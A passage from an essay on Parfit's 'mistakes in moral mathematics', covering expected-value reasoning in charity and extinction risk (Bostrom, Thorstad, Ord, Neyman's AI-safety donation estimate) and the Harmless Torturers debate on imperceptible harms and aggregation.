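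Averages can also lead donors to the opposite error. Côté and Steuwer (2022), in *Better vaguely right than precisely wrong in effective altruism*, say that charity evaluators predict what the next dollar will do from what earlier dollars did. This works for bed nets, since one more net does about as much good as the last, but it fails for campaigns against customs such as female genital mutilation, which persists partly because men refuse to marry women who have not undergone it. The first families to refuse may make their daughters worse off. Once enough families refuse, the disadvantage disappears and the rest have reason to stop too. Footbinding lasted a thousand years in China and ended within a generation after a large enough minority gave it up. Just before that point, an evaluator who looked only at past results would have seen almost no benefit from the money spent.

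If a campaign had to win over between one and 10,000 families to end the custom, and every number were equally likely, Kagan's reasoning would give each family a 1 in 10,000 chance of being the one that ended it. Côté and Steuwer think donors know too little to assign such chances. Pollsters can measure how close an election in Pennsylvania is, but only China practised footbinding, so nobody could have learned its tipping point from another country. Côté and Steuwer conclude that a donor may reasonably support either bed nets or campaigns of this kind. Their argument is strong against extrapolating from past results but weaker against expected benefit itself, because treating an unknown chance as zero is also a bad guess.

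### Extinction and fanaticism

The same multiplication has had its largest effect on cause prioritization, the comparison of whole problem areas. Longtermists, who give great weight to effects on the far future, use it to argue for work against human extinction. The best-known version is a 2013 calculation by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, which Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, examines in detail. Suppose that a billion people live on Earth at any one time for the next billion years. If each lives a hundred years, there will be 10¹⁶ future lives. Reducing the chance of extinction by a millionth of one percentage point, or 10⁻⁸, then saves an expected

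*10¹⁶ × 10⁻⁸ = 10⁸ lives*,

or a hundred million. Thorstad cites GiveWell's estimate that bed nets save a life for about $5,000. At that price, saving a hundred million people from malaria would cost $500 billion.

Suppose you can either save 1,000 people for certain or take a one-in-a-trillion chance of securing all 10¹⁶ future lives. The gamble has an expected benefit of 10,000 lives, ten times that of the certain option. If you take it, you will almost certainly save nobody, and the 1,000 people will die. However small the chance, a large enough prize would give the gamble the higher expected benefit. Philosophers use the term "fanaticism" for the view that the gamble is then the better choice.

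Some people accept it and can defend it in small steps. A 99 per cent chance of saving 10,000 people seems better than the certainty of saving 1,000. Multiplying the chance by 0.99 again, and the number saved by ten, seems better still. After about 2,750 such trades, the chance is one in a trillion and the number of people who might be saved is unimaginably large. Anyone who approves of every trade, and thinks that a series of improvements adds up to an improvement, must prefer this final gamble to the certainty of saving 1,000 people.

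Others, including Bradley Monton and Nicholas Smith, whom Thorstad cites, think that a rational person may treat small enough chances as zero. They have to reject one of the trades and hold that at some point a slightly smaller chance is worse, however many more people it might save. They must also avoid the mistake of the 68,000 Pennsylvanians, which they could do by applying the cut-off to the chance that a whole effort succeeds instead of to each contributor's share of that chance. They could then count votes and still refuse the trillion-to-one gamble, though any particular cut-off would be arbitrary.

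### Thorstad's critique

For the sake of argument, Thorstad accepts judging acts by their expected benefit and adding up future lives, but he disputes the numbers. Bostrom multiplies by 10¹⁶ future lives, as if avoiding one catastrophe would make humanity safe for a billion years. But humanity faces a risk of extinction every century. For it to have even a 10⁻⁸ chance of surviving a billion years at a constant risk, that risk would have to be less than about two in a million per century. Many longtermists put the risk for this century at 15 to 20 per cent. If it stayed at 20 per cent, the expected number of future lives would be only four billion on Bostrom's population figure, not 10¹⁶.

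Toby Ord replied to Thorstad on the EA Forum, in the discussion of *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*. Ord says that Bostrom's argument needs only some chance that the risk will fall for all later centuries, and that one in a million would be enough. He says it does not require today's donors to bring about that fall. For comparison, the nautilus family has survived for 500 million years. The table applies both positions to a 10⁻⁸ cut in this century's risk.

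| Risk of extinction after this century | Expected future lives | Expected lives saved |
|---|---|---|
| None for a billion years | 10¹⁶ | 100 million |
| 1 per cent per century | 10¹¹ | 1,000 |
| 20 per cent per century | 4 × 10⁹ | 40 |
| 20 per cent per century, with a one-in-a-million chance of none | 1.4 × 10¹⁰ | 140 |
| 20 per cent per century, with a one-in-ten chance of none | 10¹⁵ | 10 million |

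A one-in-a-million chance of lasting safety would not come close to restoring Bostrom's figure. But Ord's own best guess of that chance is much higher, and a one-in-ten chance would restore a tenth of the figure. A comment on *Extinction risk and longtermism* argues more generally that academic critics of longtermism neglect their uncertainty about which model is right.

Thorstad's second charge concerns background risk, the chance that people who escape a pandemic will die out for some other reason. A well-known estimate found that spending $250 billion to prevent biological catastrophes would cost between 12.5 cents and $5 per year of life saved, in its most favourable model. Assuming a total risk of 20 per cent per century, Thorstad raises the cost to between $50 and $200. If the spending reduces biological risk only in the present century, the cost is between $250 and $1,000, whereas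 good global health programmes cost about $100. Ord replies that the more contentious assumption is that risk stays so high forever.

The third charge is that longtermists assume a population close to the largest that Earth or the galaxy could support. Birth rates are falling, and Thorstad cites a projection of only twenty to thirty billion more births. Ord replies that adding such scenarios would hardly change the expected total. If there is an even chance that the population dwindles away, an expected 10¹⁶ lives falls only to 5 × 10¹⁵.

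Ord also objects to the allusion to Parfit in the title of Thorstad's paper. Parfit criticized arithmetic built into common-sense morality, such as dividing lives saved by the number of rescuers, whereas Thorstad disagrees with other people's assumptions about future risk and population. Ord is right, since Thorstad multiplies chances by lives exactly as Bostrom does. Thorstad's criticism is no less important for that, because a donor who uses the right formula with bad inputs can still give to the wrong cause.

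Ord suggests that a better critique would question expected value itself, since much of the total expected value comes from unlikely, extremely long futures. If those futures are very unlikely, the longtermist has to rely on something close to fanaticism. But if lasting safety has a one-in-ten chance, that part of the argument is no more fanatical than an ordinary bet.

### One donor and the risk from AI

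Some arguments for reducing the risk from artificial intelligence need no distant generations. In October 2025, Neyman (2025), in *Consider donating to Alex Bores, author of the RAISE Act*, recommended giving to a New York state legislator who had sponsored an AI safety bill and was running for Congress. Neyman did not start from the total risk of an AI catastrophe, but from the part that the US government could change. Wise decisions instead of unwise ones would, in Neyman's view, lower the risk by five percentage points. Congress accounts for about a tenth of the government's influence, and Bores might make Congress 2 per cent better on AI. Neyman doubled the result because Bores might later hold higher office:

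*5% × 10% × 2% × 2 = 1 in 5,000*.

Someone who thinks AI will probably destroy humanity could still think this donation useless if they also think Congress can do nothing about it.

The 1 in 5,000 reduction in risk depends on Bores being elected, and a donation only makes that more likely. Neyman estimated that $85,000 given on the first day of the campaign would raise Bores's chance of winning by one percentage point. A first-day donation of $7,000, the legal maximum, would then reduce the risk by about 1 in 6 million, which is also Neyman's estimate of the chance that a typical swing-state vote decides the presidency. If the catastrophe would kill all eight billion people now alive, that donation would save about 1,300 lives in expectation, at about $5 each.

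Thorstad's corrections hardly affect that figure, because it leaves out future generations. Its weak points are the guesses about politics. If the 5, 10 and 2 per cent were each ten times too high, the cost per life would be about $5,000, no better than bed nets. Forecasters can check their election models against past results, but nobody has a comparable record for these three numbers. In the post on the 2024 election, Neyman admits that such estimates of how good something is for the world could be wrong by a factor of a hundred, or even have the wrong sign.

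The chance that a donor makes a difference can also change quickly. By April 2026, according to Neyman's *Update on the Alex Bores campaign* (2026), Bores's chance of winning had risen from 20 to 30 per cent, and Neyman thought electing Bores mattered more than before. Yet a $3,500 donation added only a little over 0.01 percentage points to that chance, compared with about 0.04 on the first day. Early donations had helped show party leaders that the campaign was strong, and heavy spending on the race had since made each extra dollar less effective.

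## Adding up effects too small to notice: the Harmless Torturers and their successors

A donor may have a tiny chance of doing great good, or may be certain to give a tiny benefit to each of very many people. Parfit thinks similar reasoning applies to both, since large numbers roughly make up for the small chance or the small benefit. But nobody can plausibly deny that a very small chance is a chance, whereas many people think that a benefit too small to notice is no benefit at all. He therefore lists ignoring very small effects (the Fourth Mistake) separately from ignoring imperceptible ones (the Fifth).

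The drivers on their way to work make the Fourth Mistake. Few of them would make one colleague 33 minutes late to save themselves ten minutes, but delaying a thousand strangers by two seconds each seems too trivial to count, although the total delay is the same. Parfit's fishermen reason in the same way. Each believes he does nothing wrong by taking more fish than he should, because he only slightly reduces what each of the others can catch, but after a few seasons none of them can feed his children.

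Parfit thinks this way of judging acts worked well enough when people lived in small communities. Anyone who did great harm there had to harm somebody noticeably, and that person could complain. Today someone can do great harm in total without giving any one person much to complain about.

### Water, switches and buttons

Parfit's first example of the Fifth Mistake is the water-cart for the wounded men, which he adapted from a case by the philosopher Jonathan Glover. If one of the thousand altruists pours in his pint while the cart still has room, each of the thousand men gets an extra thousandth of a pint, or about half a millilitre. Parfit stipulates that the water will relieve the men's thirst without affecting their health, because relief seems to be a benefit only if the person notices it. No man would notice so little water, so if unnoticed effects don't count, no altruist has any reason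 to pour, even though together they could give every man a full pint.

The same reasoning would excuse torture. In the Bad Old Days, each of a thousand torturers has one victim, who begins the day in mild pain. The torturer turns a switch a thousand times. The victim can't notice the effect of any single turn, but is in severe pain by the end. The torturers then rewire their machines so that each presses one button, which turns the switch once on all thousand machines. The victims suffer exactly as before, but each of these Harmless Torturers can say that he made nobody's pain noticeably worse.

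### Can pain get worse without anyone noticing?

The excuse relies on a claim Parfit labels (A), that a pain can't become better or worse if the person feeling it could not notice any difference. He shows that (A) conflicts with another plausible claim, (B), that "at least as bad as" is transitive for pains. According to (B), if a pain is at least as bad in outcome 3 as in outcome 2, and at least as bad in 2 as in 1, it must be at least as bad in 3 as in 1.

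Suppose a hundred altruists have already poured in their pints, so that each man will get a tenth of a pint. If one more altruist pours, no man can notice the difference, so by (A) each man's thirst is at least as bad as it would have been without the extra water. The same is true of each later pint. By (B), we can link these comparisons until nine hundred pints have been added and each man gets a full pint. It follows that each man's thirst is at least as bad with a full pint as with a tenth of one. That is absurd, so (A) or (B) must be false.

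Parfit rejects (A). A pain is worse, in the sense that matters morally, if the person minds it more or more strongly wants it to stop, and people can be slightly wrong about how much they mind. He returned to the point in one of his last talks, at EAGxOxford, an effective altruism conference announced for 18 to 20 November 2016 (*EA Newsletter* 2016). Parfit asked his audience to imagine a psychologist who sometimes increases a painful stimulus and sometimes does nothing, and who asks every five seconds whether the pain has got worse. A volunteer might answer "no" every time and still be in much more pain after a few minutes, just as a clock's hour hand moves even though nobody can see it moving.

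Chappell supports this with a short proof. If every setting of the torturers' machine felt exactly like the next, the first would feel exactly like the last, which it doesn't. At least one pair of neighbouring settings must therefore feel different, even if the victim can't tell them apart. The proof doesn't show whether every step adds some pain or only a few do.

Someone who keeps (A) must give up (B), but this doesn't excuse the torturers. On that view, no single press makes the pain worse but a thousand presses together do, so each press may still be wrong as one of a set that causes severe pain. Parfit says we must abandon the Fifth Mistake either way.

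### Elga's lottery

Critics dispute both transitivity and the claim that people misreport their own pain. *Against the no-difference argument* (Elga 2023) argues against the torturers' excuse without relying on either. In its version, a thousand people each decide whether to raise a hand, and the number of raised hands sets the level of a machine attached to a single victim. The victim can't distinguish neighbouring levels, but level 0 is painless and level 1,000 is horrible.

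Elga finds two premises in the excuse. The first, No Threshold, is that no level is worse than the one just below it. The second, Permissible, is that if only one person's well-being is at stake, you may do an act that is guaranteed to leave that person no worse off. Now suppose a fair draw among a thousand tickets will set the machine, and you choose which of two lotteries the victim faces.

| Ticket drawn | High lottery | Low lottery |
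|---|---|---|
| 1 | Level 1 | Level 0 |
| 2 | Level 2 | Level 1 |
| … | … | … |
| 999 | Level 999 | Level 998 |
| 1,000 | Level 1,000 | Level 999 |

1. In every row, the high lottery gives a level just one above the low lottery's. By No Threshold, the victim is no worse off with the high lottery, whichever ticket comes up.
2. By Permissible, you may therefore choose the high lottery.
3. If you may impose the high lottery when nothing but the victim's well-being is at stake, it can't be worse for him than the low one.
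4. But it is worse. Both lotteries give an equal chance of every level from 1 to 999. The only difference is that the high lottery has a 1 in 1,000 chance of horrible pain where the low lottery has the same chance of no pain.

Steps 3 and 4 contradict each other, so No Threshold and Permissible can't both be true. Anyone who uses Permissible to excuse raising a hand must therefore accept that the steps are not all harmless.

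The lotteries also resemble a real torturer's choice. If he thinks every number of other presses from 0 to 999 is equally likely, his own press swaps the low lottery for the high one. Each victim then has a 1 in 1,000 chance of full torture instead of a 1 in 1,000 chance of no pain. Over a thousand victims, his press adds one person tortured in expectation. Chappell gets the same figure by averaging the pain over all the presses, much as Kagan averages over chickens. But Elga's argument doesn't show which steps do the harm, so it doesn't establish that a torturer who knows the machine stands at exactly 500 does harm by pressing.

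### One torturer at work

Parfit offers two explanations of why the Harmless Torturers act wrongly. The single-act explanation is that each torturer adds a little pain to each of a thousand victims, which adds up to as much pain as he used to inflict on one. The joint-effect explanation is that each torturer belongs to a group that together inflicts severe pain, even if his own act hurts nobody.

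The two explanations differ on the case of the Single Torturer. One morning, only one torturer comes to work. The victims happen to be in natural pain already, about as bad as after five hundred turns. He presses the button, knowing that the effect will be just like that of the five hundred and first turn on an ordinary day. If the single-act explanation is right, he acts as wrongly as ever. If he does nothing wrong, only the joint-effect explanation can account for why the torturers act wrongly on ordinary days.

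Parfit was inclined to think that the Single Torturer acts wrongly, but he knew many people who disagreed, so in 1984 he recommended the joint-effect explanation as less controversial. He conceded that if the Single Torturer is innocent, the Fifth Mistake is only a special case of the Second, which is ignoring the effects of a set of acts. Counting them as two separate mistakes might then be unfair.

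In *Fairness, Participation and the Real Problem of Collective Harm*, Nefsky asks what makes a torturer a member of the harmful group. If pressing his button makes no difference to the pain, he can say that the other 999 caused it. Nefsky compares him to a man called Small, who has the muscles of a two-year-old and joins some friends in pushing a car uphill. Small's pushing doesn't make the car go faster or the others' work easier, so it can hardly be his fair share of the job. An altruist whose pint of water relieves nobody's thirst seems to be in the same position. He might add it to show support, but wearing a T-shirt in favour of the "rehydration project" would do that equally well. Parfit's own test of membership doesn't help, because, as Nefsky reports, Parfit admitted in 1986 that his principles leave out the acts he wanted to include.

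Nefsky thinks a pint may help relieve the men's thirst even if their thirst would have been just as bad without it. If Parfit is right about pain, a simpler answer is that the pint relieves each man slightly and Small's push does nothing. But then the altruist belongs to the group because of the effect of a single act, so the joint-effect explanation depends on the effects of single acts.

Parfit drew this conclusion himself in his unfinished 1988 draft, where he had already withdrawn the charge of the Second Mistake. He argues that we must count as members of a harmful group only people whose acts have real, though imperceptible, effects. He also replaces the Single Torturer with a torturer's innocent nephew, who is offered a turn on the machine during a holiday. The uncle says that lightning has already half-primed the switches. If he is lying and other torturers primed them, the nephew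 is acting with a group; otherwise he is acting alone. The victims feel the same either way, and it is hard to believe that pressing the button is wrong in one case and innocent in the other.

In the draft, Parfit still found a use for thinking about groups. A driver in Los Angeles with a broken exhaust purifier may feel nothing about the trace of pollution he adds to each neighbour's air, but he may feel more if he remembers that he and other drivers are together shortening some people's lives. Parfit thought it even better to imagine all the harm from one exhaust falling on one person.

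In the 2016 talk, however, he again preferred the joint-effect explanation. He still thought it important that we can appeal to single acts, and defended the other view because it is "less counterintuitive". That is a reason to use it to persuade people, but it doesn't answer Nefsky or the case of the nephew.

### Risk instead of pain

In *Parfit and Mistakes in Moral Mathematics*, Shrader-Frechette (1987) agrees that people should not ignore tiny effects on large numbers of people, but she rejects Parfit's way of showing it. She thinks pain is a poor model of harm, since a chemical can damage people who feel nothing. She also doubts that we can know whether "at least as bad as" is transitive for pains if people can be mistaken about how bad their pains are. She warns that blaming people for what a group does gives each of them a way to avoid responsibility. About 400,000 American servicemen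 were exposed to fallout from nuclear tests between 1951 and 1962, but she reports that courts had awarded benefits to only ten, because claimants could not prove that all the exposures needed to cause their injuries had taken place.

Her solution is to count added risk as a harm in itself. Scientists estimated that one rad of radiation causes about 0.0002 cancers, so giving one rad to each of 5,000 people causes about one cancer in expectation. This method requires no view about groups, fits well with Parfit's own treatment of small chances, and seems to be the better one for pollution.

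It doesn't replace Parfit's argument, though. He had set radiation aside as uncontroversial, because a cancer is perceptible even if its cause is not. In the torture case, Shrader-Frechette suggests that a jolt may harm the victim by bringing him closer to the point at which the next jolt will hurt. This is little help with the Single Torturer, because no further jolt follows his.

### A year for one or a minute for a million

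In the 2016 talk, Parfit describes a broader version of the difficulty, which he calls the Triviality Problem. Many people believe that we ought to give one person an extra year of life rather than give each of a million people an extra minute. Suppose a million helpers each face this choice, with another million people to help. If each helper gives a year to a different person, everyone helped gains one year, but if each helper gives a minute to all of them, everyone helped gains a million minutes, or about 1.9 years. The same arithmetic applies to sparing people a year or a minute of pain.

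This shows that preferring the year is a bad policy for a million helpers. Chappell argues that it is also wrong for a single helper who chooses once. The value of giving a million people a minute each doesn't depend on how often others have done the same. If a million such gifts are worth more than a million single years, each gift must be worth more than one year.

The argument fails when repetition changes the effect. Fifty painkillers in an hour may kill someone even though one would help them, so we can't infer the harm of one from the harm of fifty. Extra minutes of life need not interact in this way, but the argument requires them to be ordinary minutes. Chappell notes that several extra minutes on a deathbed might be worth very little, while one extra minute earlier in life could let someone finish an important project.

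According to a comment on the transcript, Parfit's friend Anders Sandberg tested the idea after the talk by asking about the moral relevance of Apple laptops taking half a second longer to start. If a hundred million people started one every day, the delay would add up to about 580 days of waiting per day, or an eighty-year lifetime every seven weeks. This is not as bad as killing someone every seven weeks, because people who wait are still alive and can look out of the window, so waiting half a second is less bad than losing half a second of life. But the wait is still slightly bad for each person, and on Parfit's view the total matters.

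Opponents of this kind of adding up, which philosophers call aggregation, often cite a case by T. M. Scanlon. Jones has had an accident in the transmitter room of a television station, and the only way to spare him an hour of severe pain is to interrupt the broadcast of a football match that very many people are enjoying. Most people would help Jones, however large the audience. Parfit replied in a 2003 paper that Jones should come first because he is so much worse off, and that small benefits can still add up. If they could not, it might be right to take a dollar from each of a billion poor people and give a billion dollars to someone rich.

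On Parfit's view, some enormous number of viewers would still outweigh Jones. Chappell accepts this and says we can't trust our intuitions here, because intuitively we hardly distinguish a million people from a number too large to imagine. This argument casts doubt on the intuition about Jones but isn't evidence that it is false.

The opponents have a better reply to Parfit's example of the million helpers. In that example, everyone who misses a year gets 1.9 years in minutes, so nobody has a complaint. But when the choice is made only once, one person loses a year and nothing makes up for it. Philosophers such as Alex Voorhoeve think morality should give some weight to comparing people's claims one by one. They can accept that the minutes are worth more in total, as Chappell's argument shows, and still choose to give one person the year, because they deny that the total settles what we ought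 to do.

They can also condemn the Harmless Torturers, since every victim ends up in severe pain. But they can't easily use the single-act explanation, because it adds together tiny effects on a thousand different people. So they need the joint-effect explanation, which requires an answer to Nefsky.

### Emissions and the choice of causes

Parfit's main practical example in the talk is global warming. Winds mix the carbon dioxide from every car, aeroplane and power station, and it stays in the air for centuries, so equal amounts do about equal harm whoever emits them. To show how the harm can exceed the benefit, he imagines a million people who each avoid an hour of pain by causing a millionth of a day of pain, less than a tenth of a second, to each of a million others. Together they spare themselves a million hours of pain and cause a million days of it, 24 times as much.

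We can therefore estimate the harm done by one flight by multiplying the total harm from emissions by the flight's share of those emissions. This resembles the Share-of-the-Total View, but it is not a mistake as long as an extra tonne does as much harm as the average tonne. If each further degree of warming does more damage than the last, the estimate is too low. Opponents of aggregation also have reason to care about the result, because Parfit expects emissions to kill many people, and a death is not a trivial loss.

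The dispute matters more in choices between causes. Saving a child who then lives another fifty years adds about 26 million minutes of life. If the same money could give thirty million people one ordinary minute each, the minutes would do more good by Parfit's arithmetic, but his opponents would still save the child. Effective altruists seldom face that choice, since malaria and pandemics both kill people. The 1988 draft describes the more common error of sponsoring one particular child when Oxfam could do more good by spreading the same money over many people.

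Small reductions in the risk of extinction are harder to classify. On Neyman's figures, a first-day donation to Alex Bores lowers everyone's risk of dying in an AI catastrophe by about 1 in 6 million. For a person with forty years left to live, that adds about three and a half minutes of life expectancy. An opponent of aggregation who judges the donation by how much it improves each person's prospects will see a trivial benefit to eight billion people, and should prefer to save one child for certain. But the donation can also be seen as a small chance of preventing eight billion deaths, and the objection to adding up trivial benefits doesn't apply if we count how much each person would lose in the catastrophe.
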